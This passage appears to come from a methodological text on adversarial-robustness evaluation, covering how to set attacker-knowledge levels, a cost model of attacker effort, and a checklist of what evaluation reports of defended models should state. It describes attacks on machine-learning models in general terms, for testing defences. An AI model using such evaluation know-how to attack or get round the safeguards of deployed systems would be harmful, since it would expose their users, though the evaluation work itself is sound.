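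The level of attacker knowledge that should decide whether to deploy a system depends on how much harm a successful attack would do and whether the defender could recover. A mail provider can tolerate some spam, so the average result over likely attackers is a reasonable guide. If one success could cause great harm, or if the defender can't withdraw what it has released, the level with the most knowledgeable attacker is the safer standard. The defender should choose the deciding level before seeing the results, so that it can't pick the highest one its defence survived.

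A decision based on an average also requires an estimate of how common each attacker is. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison of one undefended and two defended image classifiers. One defended model made more errors on ordinary images than the undefended model, so it was the better choice only if attackers of the assumed kind were present at least 7.1% of the time. The other defended model was not the best choice at any frequency of attack.

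Survey figures on access can't supply these estimates, because they don't show how many people attack. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* approaches the problem through the attacker's costs. In its simple model of an attack on an industrial plant, an attacker who has already gained a share α of the total value V must decide whether to spend time studying the internal network to get the rest. The extra work pays only if

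p(1 − α)V e^(−δt) > C,

where p is the chance of success, C the cost, t the time needed and δ the rate at which the prize loses value. The paper's illustrative figures are V = 1,000, p = 0.8, δ = 0.8 and C = 200. If the attacker already has half the value, further study pays only if it takes less than about 0.87 units of time. Nobody knows the real figures for most systems, but the model suggests that fewer attackers will seek knowledge that is slow or expensive to acquire. Publishing an evaluation may lower that cost by explaining the defence to everyone.

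### What a report has to state

"Level 2" has no fixed meaning, so readers can compare two reports only if each one states:

- **The system:** its version, the dates of the tests and any changes between levels.
- **The goal:** what counts as success, who or what judges it, and whether the defence uses a similar judge.
- **The capability:** the permitted inputs and changes, the number of queries and what they return, the computing power, and whether the attacker can retrain the model.
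- **The knowledge:** every item the attacker has at each level, and whether it is exact, a substitute or an estimate.
- **The secrets:** anything withheld at the top level, how the defender would replace it, and why queries wouldn't reveal it.
- **The order:** why the tester added knowledge in that order, and whether it chose the order before seeing results.
- **The attacks:** which ones the tester tried at each level, how much effort went into them, and which results came from a lower level.
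- **The results:** the number of attempts, the uncertainty, the error rate without an attack and the cost to honest users.

Gilmer and colleagues would also add to a threat model at least one real system that faces the attacker described. If a defence increases ordinary errors, they ask its designers to explain why users should tolerate the extra errors.

Suppose two reports use the same goal, capability and test inputs, and both give a 20% attack success rate at level 2. If the second report's attacker knows everything the first one knows and also has the training data, the second defence has passed the harder test, provided both testers found attacks close to the best possible. If one attacker has the training data and the other has the weights, neither knows everything the other knows, so the matching levels and success rates don't show which defence is stronger.
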